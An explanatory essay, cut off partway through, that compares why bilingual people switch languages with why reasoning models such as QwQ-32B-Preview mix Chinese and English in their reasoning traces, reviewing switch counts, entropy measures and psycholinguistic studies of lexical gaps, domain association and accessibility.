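# Why bilingual people switch language, and where reasoning models do

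## Language switching in people and in reasoning models

Code-switching means changing from one language to another within a conversation, sentence or text. A Mandarin speaker might say 我明天有个 meeting ("I have a meeting tomorrow"). In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) attribute code-switching to social and cognitive causes, including speakers' ethnic and linguistic identity and how well they know each language.

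The office sentence is Chinese with one English word inserted. It still follows Chinese grammar, so the measure word 个 stands before *meeting* just as it would before a Chinese noun. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammatical frame the matrix language. A speaker can also change language for a whole clause, as in 我明天有个会, but I can come after lunch, where English grammar takes over at *but*. This difference matters when explaining why people switch, because someone who can't think of a Chinese word has a reason to insert the English one but no obvious reason to stay in English afterwards.

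Borrowing a word is different from switching languages. The Chinese word 沙发 (*shāfā*, "sofa") came from English, but people who know no English use it every day, with Chinese sounds and characters, so saying it isn't switching. Single words can be hard to classify, since an English term that a whole profession uses in Chinese may be becoming a Chinese word.

Psycholinguists have proposed several triggers for switching. One is a lexical gap, where the language in use, or the speaker's own vocabulary in it, has no suitable word. Another is accessibility, where the speaker knows the word in both languages but it comes to mind faster in the other one. The topic can also trigger a switch, as when someone who learned chemistry in English changes to English to discuss it. Mental load may also play a part, because a hard task leaves less effort for keeping to one language.

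Language models that write out their reasoning step by step also switch languages partway through. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) list lexical gaps and cognitive load among people's reasons for mixing languages and suggest that models may have similar needs. They find that the most common patterns in one model's output "mirror common human multilingual behavior". In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) instead distinguish human code-switching, which they describe as intentional and meaningful, from models' language changes, which they treat as unintended.

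The disagreement is about what causes the switches. An English technical term in a Chinese sentence looks the same whether the writer could not recall the Chinese term, never learned it, or had encountered the English one far more often. The triggers for switching in people may therefore also explain switching in models, or they may only be a convenient way to describe it.

### How a model comes to write a word in another language

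A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. A model bilingual in Chinese and English has tokens from both languages in the same vocabulary, and nothing in this procedure restricts it to one language, so the next token can be in either.

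Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A common variant, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 97%, so that very unlikely tokens never appear.

Suppose a Chinese sentence has reached "because the division will be", and the model assigns 40% probability to the English token *undefined* and 35% and 25% to the opening tokens of two Chinese synonyms. Greedy decoding picks *undefined* every time, although the Chinese options total 60%. Sampling picks it in about four runs out of ten. A model can therefore switch to English even when Chinese is more likely overall.

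Reasoning models write out their working in a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Many are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose final answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The reward does not directly constrain the reasoning, so a correct solution in two languages gets the same reward as a correct solution in one. Li and colleagues attribute the onset of frequent language mixing to RLVR, though they call this claim preliminary.

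### What the switches look like, and how often they occur

Li and colleagues report mainly on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model the Qwen team released in 2024. They gave it MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high-school and early undergraduate level, once in Chinese and once in English.

One problem in Chinese was to find the polar coordinates of the point (0,3). The model began its short solution in Chinese, gave the conversion formulas, and ended a Chinese sentence about division by zero with the English word *undefined*. The next line restated the given point in English, and the line after that was in Chinese. A later sentence began in Chinese and switched to English for a clause about the positive y-axis. In other traces, the model wrote in Chinese that the problem might contain a mistake, continued with *perhaps* or *maybe*, and stayed in English.

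Of the answers to Chinese prompts, 77.4% contained at least one switch, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem. Of the answers to English prompts, only 0.6% did, or three in 500. Switches into Chinese are rare. In one, the model wrote a long solution to a puzzle about invented currencies entirely in English, then put 一致的结果是 ("the consistent result is") before "6 Trinkets" and went back to English.

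Even with Chinese prompts, only 4.28% of the tokens were in the other language, so the output was usually Chinese text with short English passages. The model's accuracy was nearly the same with Chinese prompts (90.6%) as with English ones (92.6%). A general weakness at mathematics in Chinese is therefore unlikely to explain why the model switched so much more with Chinese prompts, although the Chinese score includes any help the English passages gave.

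Li and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so each switch they counted began with the token the model rated most probable at that point. Random sampling therefore cannot explain any of the switches, but greedy output may differ from what users see. Li and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding may explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for mixing languages, mixed less in their tests than its successor, DeepSeek-R1.

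Models other than QwQ show the same imbalance. Lin and Jurgens collected traces from 17 models in 23 languages and found plenty of spontaneous switching, but they left English prompts out of their measurements because these seldom produce any. Models also switch into languages other than English. Lin and Jurgens treat the language with the most tokens in a trace as its matrix language, as a rule of thumb, and for prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai that language was often Chinese. Hindi speakers who mix in Chinese are uncommon, and Lin and Jurgens remark that models' choices of language do not follow what one would expect from people.

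### Measuring a switch

Li and colleagues define a switch point as the first text token in the new language, ignoring anything that belongs to no particular language. Their program removes formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters, then sorts the rest into runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters. It also discards single letters, function names such as *sin*, and strings of two or three capitals, which in a geometry problem usually name a line or a triangle.

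These rules keep "triangle ABC" from being counted as English, but they also exclude real English abbreviations, such as LCM for "least common multiple", in a Chinese sentence. The program identifies languages by script, so it would count a French word as English. It also counts an inserted English word as two switches, one into English and one back out, but a permanent move into English as only one. An average of 7.22 switches may therefore represent only three or four inserted words.

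English can also arrive in Chinese characters, where a count by script misses it altogether. Jay (2026), in *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不*, a column for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, collects programmers' complaints about the Chinese in which Claude and other current models report on finished coding work. One baffling phrase was 单腿哑火, roughly "single leg misfires". A commenter explained it as a literal rendering of "one leg is dead", *leg* being what programmers call one of two parallel or backup paths. Linguists would call this a loan translation and would probably not count it as a switch, but it shows English usage shaping a Chinese text without leaving a single Latin letter. (The complaints concern reports to users, not reasoning traces.)

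Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the whole trace instead. Their work, by Lin and Jurgens's account, covers the DeepSeek-R1 family, QwQ-32B, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 15 languages. They label the language of each line and compute the entropy of the result,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of lines in language i (the base of the logarithm only sets the unit, here bits). A trace in one language scores 0. A trace with nine lines in ten in Chinese and the tenth in English scores 0.47, and an even split between two languages scores 1. The number describes how mixed the finished text is. It does not measure how uncertain the model was at any point while writing it.

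Four invented traces, each 100 lines long and each answering a Chinese prompt, show how far apart the two measures can lie:

| Trace | Switch count | Entropy over lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with one English word in the middle of ten lines | 20 | 0 bits |
| 50 lines of Chinese, then 50 of English | 1 | 1 bit |
| Chinese and English lines in alternation | 99 | 1 bit |
| English throughout | 0 | 0 bits |

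Labelling by line misses the inserted words in the top row. Entropy does not depend on order, so it cannot distinguish a single lasting change from constant alternation. Neither measure detects the case in the bottom row, because a trace that was never in Chinese contains no switch and no mixture. Li and colleagues measure that case separately, using the share of tokens outside the language of the prompt.

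Shafique and Marchisio test whether a model reasons in the language they requested by detecting one language for the whole trace and comparing it with the requested one. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, told to reason in Arabic about Arabic mathematics problems, scored 0% at every level of difficulty. Because each trace gets only one label, the test doesn't record individual words inserted from another language.

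*x1* (2026), a study of models that adapt their reasoning language, distinguishes "language mixing", where the language changes from sentence to sentence, from "thinking-language switching", where the language of the whole reasoning context changes. The distinction matters when comparing models with people. A missing word or a slow retrieval happens at a particular place in a sentence, so only a measure that locates switch points can test for it. Someone who hears a question in Arabic and works it out in English from the first line is doing something closer to choosing a working language than to switching mid-sentence.

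### Reports on models from 2026

QwQ-32B-Preview is two years old, and its successor, QwQ-32B, already switched less often, in 29.2% of its answers to Chinese prompts. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 gives the most direct account of switching in a model released in 2026. The starting model had not been trained on reasoning traces. As its traces grew longer during reinforcement learning, foreign-language tokens began to appear in them. Trace length and the amount of training increased together, so the observation does not show which of them caused the switching.

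Microsoft AI acted against the mixing because it went along with a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed in training and those computed when the model generated text, which made training unstable. The remedy was an extra reward for staying in English,

R = max(1 − 0.005 n, 0),

where n is the number of non-English words in the trace. Each such word costs half a percent of the bonus, and after 200 of them nothing is left. The developers also found top-p sampling about as effective at preventing single foreign tokens of low probability. At least some of the foreign words, then, were rare draws from the tail of the distribution. They need no bilingual motive to explain them, and they differ in kind from the switches that Li and colleagues counted under greedy decoding.

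Other papers from 2026 mostly describe slightly older models, and they often report a change of language for the whole trace. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) looked at competition mathematics in 11 languages and found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned in English 93 to 100% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B reasoned almost entirely in English, then mostly answered in the language of the question. GLM-4.7 and MiMo-V2-Flash, two Chinese models in the same study, differed in the language of their reasoning, so recent models do not all follow the same pattern. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, reports that models reverted to another language partway through reasoning that was supposed to stay in Japanese.

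The same study notes that Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, was also trained with a language-consistency reward. Such rewards make a low count of switches in a released model hard to interpret, because the count may reflect the reward more than the lack of a tendency to switch. Li and colleagues gave this problem as a reason for confining their interventions to QwQ-32B-Preview, because public models such as DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained to keep to a single language.

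## Missing words, technical terms and subjects tied to one language

A Chinese speaker may put an English technical term into a Chinese sentence for any of three reasons. First, Chinese may lack an agreed word. For years, Chinese engineers who worked on language models wrote *token* in Latin letters because no translation had caught on. Second, Chinese may have a word that the speaker never learned. Third, the speaker may know the Chinese word but have studied the subject in English and talk about it in English every day, and so say *enzyme* instead of 酶.

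A biochemist who knows the Chinese word 酶 but says *enzyme* has a domain association, a link between a subject and one of her languages, rather than a lexical gap.

All three reasons lead to the same sentence, so the sentence alone can't tell them apart. A dictionary and a question to the speaker usually can:

| Reason for the English term | Does Chinese have a word? | Can the speaker give it when asked? |
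|---|---|---|
| Gap in the language | No | No |
| Gap in the speaker's vocabulary | Yes | No |
| Domain association | Yes | Yes |

A speaker who can give the Chinese word might still use the English one for a reason other than the subject, such as brevity or prestige. To establish that the speaker associates the subject with English, we also need to find that they use more English when talking about biochemistry than when talking about dinner.

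### Subjects and the languages people learn them in

In the 1960s the American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman introduced the concept of domains to the study of bilingualism. He used the term for recurring settings of life, such as family, religion, school or work, each with its usual people, places and topics. In a settled bilingual community, each domain tends to have its usual language. The psycholinguist François Grosjean applied the same idea to individuals and in 1997 named it the complementarity principle. It holds that bilinguals acquire and use their languages for different purposes, with different people, in different areas of life. Few need both languages for everything, so few have an equally good vocabulary in both languages for every subject.

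The principle predicts gaps in vocabulary as well as associations between subjects and languages. Someone who has only filled in tax returns in English may never have learned the Chinese word for "deductible", or may know it but think of the English word first. One way to find out which is to stop people from using English and see whether they can produce the Chinese word.

In *One day in the life of a “purist”*, Li and Tse (2002) had twelve university students go a day without speaking English. The students noted the English words they wanted but couldn't use, wrote a diary about the experience and then compared notes in a focus group. One of them wanted to invite a friend to a *wargame* in the countryside. A dictionary would give a Cantonese equivalent, literally "fight wild battle", but that expression also has a well-known second meaning that she didn't want to bring up.

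*The 'medium-of-learning effect'* reports a larger version of the experiment, with 108 educated Chinese-English bilinguals in Hong Kong and Taiwan who used only Cantonese or Mandarin for a day. Their diaries and 13 two-hour focus groups suggest that learning a subject through English leaves students dependent on English for its specialised terms. The dependence was much stronger in Hong Kong than in Taiwan. Schooling explains that difference better than gaps in the language do, since Chinese has words for most of what a university teaches, though the two places also differ in how much English people hear outside class. "Dependent" could mean that the students had never learned the Chinese terms, or that they had learned them but couldn't recall them in time.

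Adult bilinguals have number words in both languages, so a vocabulary gap can't explain which one they use for arithmetic. Dewaele (2007), in *Multilinguals' language choice for mental calculation*, asked 1,454 adult multilinguals which language they calculate in. The best predictor was how often they used a language in general, followed by how they rated their own writing in it, how far they had been socialised in it, and the context in which they had acquired it. Together with anxiety, perceived usefulness and the age at which people started learning, these factors explained over 40% of the variance for foreign languages. The language of the classroom therefore matters, but people can apparently come to calculate in another language instead if they use it all day.

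Self-reports can't show whether the other language would have taken more effort, but a brain-imaging study by Amandine Van Rinsveld and colleagues suggests that it does. They scanned twenty adults fluent in German, their first language of instruction, and French, their second, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *The Bilingual Brain Calculates Differently Depending on the Language Used* (2017). In German, the participants relied on the brain areas that usually handle numbers and words. In French, they also drew on other processes, which Medical Xpress' *The bilingual brain calculates arithmetic differently depending on the language* (2017) describes as a measurable "extra effort". But everyone had learned in German first, so the study can't separate the effect of schooling order from that of differences between the languages, such as German putting the units before the tens in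 number words.

These arithmetic studies are about the language someone uses for a whole task, which is closer to choosing a working language than to putting one English noun into a Chinese sentence. The Hong Kong diaries are more direct evidence for that kind of single-word switch.

### Chinese students who write "lease" and "basement"

*Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reanalysed 1,476 sentences that Chinese students at American universities had posted on public forums. Each sentence was in Chinese with a little English mixed in, two words on average. Examples include 洗衣房在 basement ("the laundry room is in the basement") and 你是 full-time 学生吗 ("are you a full-time student?").

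When other researchers first assembled the corpus, native speakers translated every sentence fully into Chinese. *Basement* became 地下室 and *full-time* became 全日制, both everyday words. Missing Chinese words can therefore explain very few of these switches.

A translation can exist and still be a poor fit, as the student with the wargame found. Bhattacharya checked for this by asking three native Mandarin speakers to compare the Chinese and English versions of 148 sentences, a tenth of the corpus, and to mark which one expressed the switched word more precisely, or whether they were equal. In more than two-thirds of cases the Chinese was at least as precise. The raters often disagreed, however. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is

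α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. These raters scored 0.218, which Bhattacharya calls fair. Krippendorff himself advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below about 0.67.

The two-thirds figure is also weak because raters had three options, and two of them ("Chinese" and "equal") counted as finding Chinese at least as precise. Someone choosing at random would do so 67% of the time. The ratings probably reflect some real judgement, since agreement was above chance, but they are weak evidence that precision plays little part. English may still have been the more precise choice in up to a third of cases.

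The subjects of the switched words suggest a domain association. About 20% of the words concerned renting or bed sizes (*lease*, *apartment*, *utility*, *studio*, *king*, *queen*), and another 5% were terms such as *email* and *PhD*. Bhattacharya points out that the students are unlikely to have rented their own flat before they left for America, so they first dealt with leases in English.

That explanation applies differently to *lease* and *basement*. An eighteen-year-old who has never signed a contract may well not know the Chinese for "lease", and would then use English because the Chinese word is missing from their vocabulary. Almost every Chinese adult knows 地下室 ("basement"). If the student wrote *basement* because American houses have basements and American landlords advertise them, the switch reflects a domain association rather than a missing word. We can't tell from the corpus what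 caused either switch, because it contains no information about the writers' proficiency and nobody asked them for the Chinese word.

The 20% figure also doesn't show by itself that renting draws out more English than other topics. If a fifth of the messages on the forums were about flats, a fifth of the switched words would be about flats even if the topic made no difference. One way to test this would be to count how often the same students wrote 地下室 and how often they wrote *basement*, then do the same for words from home life in China. Bhattacharya leaves the activation of domains to future work. The main analysis, of how predictable the switched words were, excludes the rental and technical terms because some writers may have had no Chinese word available.

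### Four patterns in one model's switches

Li and colleagues went through the output of QwQ-32B-Preview and described four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the other language | An English sentence with "the ratio of 相似 triangles" (相似, "similar") | The phrase is more precise or takes fewer tokens |
| English for a technical term | 这看起来有点像 Cauchy 方程的变种 ("this looks a bit like a variant of the Cauchy equation") | The model has limited capacity to store specialised translations |
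| A fixed formula of reasoning or answering | maybe 我需要找到一个多项式 ("maybe I need to find a polynomial") | Training examples contained the formula, or training did not align such cues across languages |
| A full change of language when stuck | 或者 ("or"), then "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4", then more English | A new language may help the model "clear its mind" |

Phrase-level switching was the most common pattern. It and the use of English for technical terms are the two that bear on missing words.

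The main example of a phrase-level switch is *undefined*, which QwQ used for division by zero. Li and colleagues argue that the English is less ambiguous than either Chinese option, because 无意义 can also mean "meaningless", as in a wasted effort, and 未定义 can suggest that a definition is still to come. The wargame example rests on the same argument, but the case here is much weaker. Chinese schoolbooks use 无意义 for a fraction whose denominator is zero, and no reader of a mathematics solution will think of wasted effort. *Undefined* can also suggest that a definition is still to come, as when a programmer calls a variable undefined because nobody has defined it yet. The student could also explain in a focus group why she avoided the Cantonese expression, whereas QwQ's motive is inferred entirely by people reading its output.

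Their other argument is that *undefined* takes one token and each Chinese alternative takes two. It is hard to see how this could matter at the switch point. The probability of a two-token word is

P(word) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁),

but greedy decoding, which these experiments used, doesn't compare whole words. It compares *undefined* with t₁, the opening token of the Chinese word. The probability of t₁ is at least as high as that of the whole word, because it also covers every other continuation that starts the same way. A longer Chinese word is therefore at no disadvantage when the model picks the next token. Short words could still gain an advantage over the course of training, if shorter solutions earned more reward, but a reward for correct answers alone gives no direct credit for brevity.

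Alternatively, the two Chinese synonyms may have split the Chinese share of the probability between them, so that *undefined* came first without being more precise. Checking this would require looking at the probabilities at each such point.

Chinese has a name for *Cauchy* (柯西), so the suggestion of limited storage implies that the model has trouble producing it, like a speaker with a gap in their vocabulary. But Chinese university textbooks often leave the names of foreign mathematicians in Latin letters, so "Cauchy 方程" may just be ordinary Chinese mathematical prose of the kind QwQ was trained on. A later experiment in the same paper also provides a direct counterexample, in which the model produced the full Chinese name 柯西-施瓦茨不等式 without intervention. It was replaced with "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" when Li and colleagues used a small classifier to force switches that it predicted would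 help.

Two more of their examples, *polynomial long division* and *Pythagorean identity*, are harder to classify. Chinese schoolbooks usually present the identity as the basic relation between trigonometric functions of the same angle, without naming Pythagoras, so the two languages don't match term for term. A model that uses the English name doesn't necessarily lack a Chinese one.

Both the suggested reasons and the objections are interpretations of examples. A test would count how often QwQ wrote 柯西 and how often it wrote *Cauchy* over many problems, and check whether the proportion changed with the subject.

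Lin and Jurgens built their categories more systematically. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the switching in the traces they had collected, clustered the descriptions by topic and sorted the clusters by hand. A human evaluator found 85 of 100 sampled descriptions plausible. One category covers the language used for technical terms. Another, lexical retention, covers words that stay in the language of the prompt when the model reasons in a different one, so the foreign word need not be an English term in a non-English sentence. The categories show which language a term appears in, but not whether the model could have produced it in the other language.

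### Scoring English and Chinese terms side by side

Yang, Wang and Luo (2026), in *ChiEngMixBench*, came closer to a controlled test. They collected posts from Chinese technical communities such as CSDN and Zhihu, where people write about AI in Chinese with a good deal of English mixed in. From these they made 1,706 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a term is in English or Chinese, and then computed how probable each version of the term was under a given model. The score of a term t of L tokens in a context C is its average log probability per token:

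S(t | C) = (1/L) Σ log P(xᵢ | C, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The English preference rate is the share of pairs in which the English term scores higher. Across nine open-weight models, it ranged from 7.6% for Gemma-2-9B-It to 21.6% for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. Every model therefore scored the Chinese term higher in at least 78% of the pairs, even though the contexts came from communities where mixing languages is normal.

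A few terms showed the opposite pattern. *API* scored higher than its Chinese equivalent in all the models tested, by as much as 0.937 in Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are logarithms, so this difference means the English term had about 2.6 times the probability per token. *Label* scored about 0.4 lower than its Chinese equivalent. Yang and colleagues attribute the result for *API* to a lexical gap, because Chinese has no equivalent that is equally short and precise. Chinese does have a term for it, 应用程序接口, but it is six characters long. Another explanation is that Chinese programmers write *API* so often that it is arguably now a Chinese word, and a model that assigns it a high probability is following Chinese usage. Comparing *API* with *label*, which has the short equivalent 标签, doesn't show which explanation is right, because professions also tend to borrow terms that have no short translation.

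Specialised English terms score slightly better against their Chinese counterparts than general ones do, but the difference should be clearer if technical vocabulary as such drew models towards English. In eight of the nine models, the gap between the English and the Chinese score was 0.03 to 0.07 more favourable to English for specialised terms, or roughly 3 to 7% in probability per token. In TinyLlama, a small model trained on English, it was 0.03 less favourable. Only 133 of the pairs involve general terms, and Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference. Single terms don't always follow the trend. In the scores they print for a Qwen model, the specialised *vocab* trails its Chinese counterpart by 0.61, while the general *zero* trails by 0.47.

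The averaging also makes it hard to infer behaviour from the preference rate. Suppose an English term is a single token with a probability of 0.4, and its Chinese equivalent is two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and then 0.9, because the second character is nearly certain after the first. The English scores −0.92 and the Chinese −0.86, so this pair counts as a preference for Chinese. Greedy decoding would still produce the English term, because 0.4 is higher than 0.2. A model can therefore switch more often than a low preference rate suggests.

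None of the nine was a reasoning model, and scoring a ready-made sentence is different from writing a long solution. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had models answer technical questions. One question, written in Chinese, was how the accuracy of *NER* (named-entity recognition) affects later *Relation Extraction*, with both terms in English. In its answer, DeepSeek-V3 kept the abbreviation *NER* but translated the full term *Relation Extraction* into Chinese (关系抽取), much as a Chinese engineer might.

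### Science subjects and the trouble with symbols

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models questions from 18 subjects of a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured the mixture of languages in the reasoning line by line. The models mixed languages more in mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science than in the humanities, the social sciences and the remaining subjects. Accuracy showed no matching gap, so the difference doesn't seem to come simply from the science questions being harder.

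This appears to fit a domain association. Much scientific writing is in English, so a model trained on it might turn to English for physics and stay in French for world religions. Wang and colleagues measured language line by line, which misses most single terms, so the switches they detected must be mostly whole lines in another language. In that respect they resemble the switches in the studies of calculation, where people change the language of an entire task.

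Some of the measured language mixing may come from equations. Scientific reasoning contains many lines such as "2x + 3 = 11", and a language detector has to label those too. Wang and colleagues marked a line as "unknown" when the detector's confidence fell below 0.5, and they note that these lines usually mixed languages or consisted mostly of symbols. They don't say whether they counted "unknown" as a separate language when calculating entropy. If they did, a trace written entirely in French would score as mixed because of its equations. Formulas that the detector confidently mistook for English would have the same effect.

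It wouldn't take many. If six lines in a hundred carry a different label from the rest, the entropy is 0.33 bits. The value for high-school mathematics in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the models tested, was 0.32. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2, it would take about ten lines.)

The ranking of the subjects also suggests that formulas may account for some of the measured mixing. If English terminology were the cause, computer science should rank near the top, since so many of its terms are English in origin, but it comes last of the four high-school sciences in all ten models for which Wang and colleagues list values. In the 70B model, high-school mathematics scored 0.32, physics 0.27, chemistry 0.20 and computer science 0.15. Ranking the subjects by number of equations would probably give roughly the same order. Difficulty and the length of the traces could produce a similar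 order too, so the ranking doesn't prove that symbols are the cause. Symbols also can't explain all the mixing, because models wrote whole passages of English and Chinese in answer to prompts in other languages. Li and colleagues removed formulas before they counted switches, and the comparison between subjects needs to be repeated with that step.

### Terms that the models can already produce

QwQ's solution to the polar-coordinates problem, the one with *undefined* in it, is good evidence against the missing-word explanation, because the model uses both the Chinese and the English terms for the same things. It measures the angle from the 正x轴 (positive x-axis) in one sentence and from the "positive x-axis" a few lines later. At the end it gives the 最终答案 (final answer), immediately followed by the heading "Final Answer".

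When Li and colleagues blocked all English words, QwQ still solved about 85% of the MATH500 problems in Chinese, 5.6 percentage points fewer than before. On questions from China's college entrance examination, it did better without English. The model could have reached correct answers by using paraphrases in place of standard Chinese terms it lacked. But if gaps in its Chinese vocabulary caused most of its switches, the ban would probably have hurt its performance much more.

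Vocabulary gaps are more plausible in languages that make up little of a model's training data. DeepSeek-R1 officially supports only English and Chinese, but Lin and Jurgens also examined its answers to prompts in languages such as Yoruba, Swahili and Burmese. They compare much of the switching across their models to compensatory switching, in which people move to their stronger language to make up for a weaker one. Even in these languages, switching doesn't reliably supply the right word. For Burmese prompts, a second model rated the mixed text in the traces as fluent but the switched terms as less accurate.

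Of the three reasons, domain association best fits the switching between Chinese and English. In a model, the association can only be statistical. If most of the worked solutions in its training text were in English, a mathematical context will raise the probability of English words even after a Chinese sentence. This would explain why QwQ often switched from Chinese into English but hardly ever switched into Chinese when the prompt was in English. It remains a conjecture, because none of these studies compares a model's switches with how often each term appears in each language in its training text. The entrance-examination questions also fit this explanation poorly. Li and colleagues expect problems of that kind to occur mainly in Chinese in the training text, yet QwQ still switched into English when it solved them.

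Domain association also explains the direction of a switch better than its timing. The polar-coordinates solution stays on the same subject throughout, so any link between that subject and English stays the same too. Something else must have changed between the sentence with 正x轴 and the one with "positive x-axis".

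## Ease of retrieval and activation of the other language

Even within one subject, some words come to mind more easily than others. A Mandarin speaker in America may know both 地下室 and *basement* but think of *basement* first. Psychologists use the term accessibility for how quickly and reliably a speaker can retrieve a known word. Unlike a word the speaker lacks (a lexical gap), a less accessible word eventually comes to mind, so researchers can measure accessibility by timing how long people take to name things.

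### Two languages active at once

Speed of retrieval matters because bilinguals don't seem to turn one language off while they use the other. Gullifer, Kroll and Dussias (2013), in *When Language Switching has No Apparent Cost*, had proficient Spanish-English bilinguals read sentences and say a marked word aloud. They said it faster when it was a cognate, a word with a similar form in both languages, such as *piano*. This happened in both Spanish and English sentences, which suggests that the other language was active even when the sentence gave no reason to use it.

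If both languages are active, *basement* and 地下室 compete whenever the speaker wants to mention a basement. In the psychologist David Green's Inhibitory Control Model (1998), speakers resolve this competition by suppressing the unwanted language in proportion to how active it is. *Adaptive language control between comprehension and production in bilinguals* (2026) describes how the model explains why switching slows people down. Suppose a speaker whose English is much stronger than her Spanish is naming pictures in Spanish. She has to suppress her English strongly, so if she has to name the next picture in English, she needs extra time to undo the suppression. Switching into Spanish usually takes her less extra time, because she didn't have to suppress her Spanish as much.

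Green and Abutalebi (2013) argue in *Language control in bilinguals* that speakers adapt how they control their languages to the people around them. Someone who speaks Basque to one colleague and Spanish to another has to keep track of who is listening. Among friends who mix both languages freely, they can use words from either. On this account, a switch can occur because a word in the other language is especially easy to retrieve, or because suppression of that language has weakened, for instance under mental load.

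### Pictures that people can name in either language

In laboratory studies, researchers usually show people a flag or a colour to tell them which language to use, so the results can't show when people would switch by choice. In experiments published in 2009, Tamar Gollan and Victor Ferreira let Spanish-English bilinguals choose which language to name pictures in. Speakers with about equal command of both languages switched on 35% of the pictures, and speakers with one clearly stronger language switched on 24%. English-dominant speakers tended to use Spanish for pictures with common names and English for those with rarer names.

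But common words are easy in both languages, so this pattern doesn't show that people choose whichever word comes faster. De Bruin, Samuel and Duñabeitia (2018), in *Voluntary language switching*, tested that directly with 96 young Spanish-Basque bilinguals. Each participant first named thirty pictures in each language separately, which gave a naming time for each word. They then completed 360 trials in which they could use either language. The slower a participant had been to name a picture in Basque, the more often they later named it in Spanish, and vice versa.

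Only the participant's own naming time mattered. The average time across all participants had no detectable effect, and neither did word length, word frequency or general proficiency in Basque. Even a person's own naming time had a modest effect. With everything else at its average, the fitted model is

log [P(Spanish) / P(Basque)] = −0.286 + 0.187 z,

where z is how slowly the participant had named the picture in Basque, in standard deviations from the mean. The probability of choosing Spanish is 43% for a picture named at average speed and 48% for one named a standard deviation more slowly. A single naming time is a noisy measure, so the real link may be stronger. But the instructions also asked participants to use the word that came to mind first, which comes close to telling them to follow accessibility. People in conversation have other reasons for choosing a word.

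Participants switched on about 41% of the free trials, even though each switch took extra time. They were still faster overall when free to mix languages than when they had to stay in one. On trials without a switch, they named pictures 70 milliseconds faster than in the single-language blocks in the first experiment and 34 milliseconds faster in the second. Practice with the pictures can't explain this, because in a similar task where people had to use the language indicated by a flag, mixing made them 25 milliseconds slower. Keeping to one language evidently takes effort too, since speakers must also produce the words that are slow to retrieve in that language.

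*Dual-tasking while using two languages* (2023) found about the same slowdown per switch in Mandarin-English bilinguals who responded to tones while naming pictures. In *Speaking Two Languages for the Price of One*, Kleinman and Gollan (2016) eliminated the slowdown by telling participants to choose the easier language for each picture and use it every time that picture came back.

| Experiment | Who chose the language | Extra time for a switch |
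|---|---|---|
| De Bruin and colleagues, first group | The speaker, on every trial | 46 ms |
| De Bruin and colleagues, second group | The speaker, on every trial | 40 ms |
| The same second group | A flag | 32 ms |
| *Dual-tasking while using two languages* | The speaker, on every trial | 35 ms |
| The same participants | A cue | 44 ms |
| Kleinman and Gollan | The speaker, once for each picture | None |

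When Kleinman and Gollan told people to use whichever word came to mind first, switching slowed them again, by as much as it did with cues. Accessibility alone doesn't easily explain this, because both instructions let people use the more accessible word. Perhaps people who choose afresh each time have to resolve the same competition between words, while someone who has settled on *perro* for the dog only has to repeat it. In that case, switching without slowing down may depend as much on a memorised answer as on an accessible word. It can also happen when switching is the default, which is how Gollan and Goldrick explain one of Gollan and Ferreira's experiments, where participants had to use each language about equally often and switching didn't slow them.

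Brain recordings also suggest that spontaneous switching takes little control. In *Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild*, Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017) had people name pictures when cued by a colour, a monolingual's face or a bilingual's face. They could use either language with the bilinguals. Switching produced extra activity in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate regions associated with control, except when the cue was a bilingual's face. But *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (2026) argues that free switching may involve a different kind of control, not just less of it.

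### From single words to conversation

In a sentence, unlike a row of unrelated pictures, grammar and the preceding words limit what can come next. *The effect of lexical accessibility on Spanish-English intra-sentential codeswitching* describes an experiment in which bilinguals produced whole sentences in Spanish. They switched more often when the English word was more accessible. They also spoke for longer when it was more accessible, even if they didn't switch. This fits the idea of competition, since an accessible English word seems to slow speakers down even when they don't use it.

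For spontaneous speech, Xu, Markowska and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Bilingual Lexical Processing Through Code-Switching Speech*, used recorded conversations between Mandarin-English bilinguals in Singapore and Spanish-English bilinguals in Miami. Nobody had timed how quickly these speakers could name each word, so Xu and colleagues estimated accessibility from a network of meanings. Each word is a point, and the link between two words is stronger the more similar the contexts in which they occur. The clustering coefficient of a word u measures how closely its neighbours resemble one another:

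C(u) = 2 / [k(k − 1)] × Σ (w_uv · w_uw · w_vw)^(1/3).

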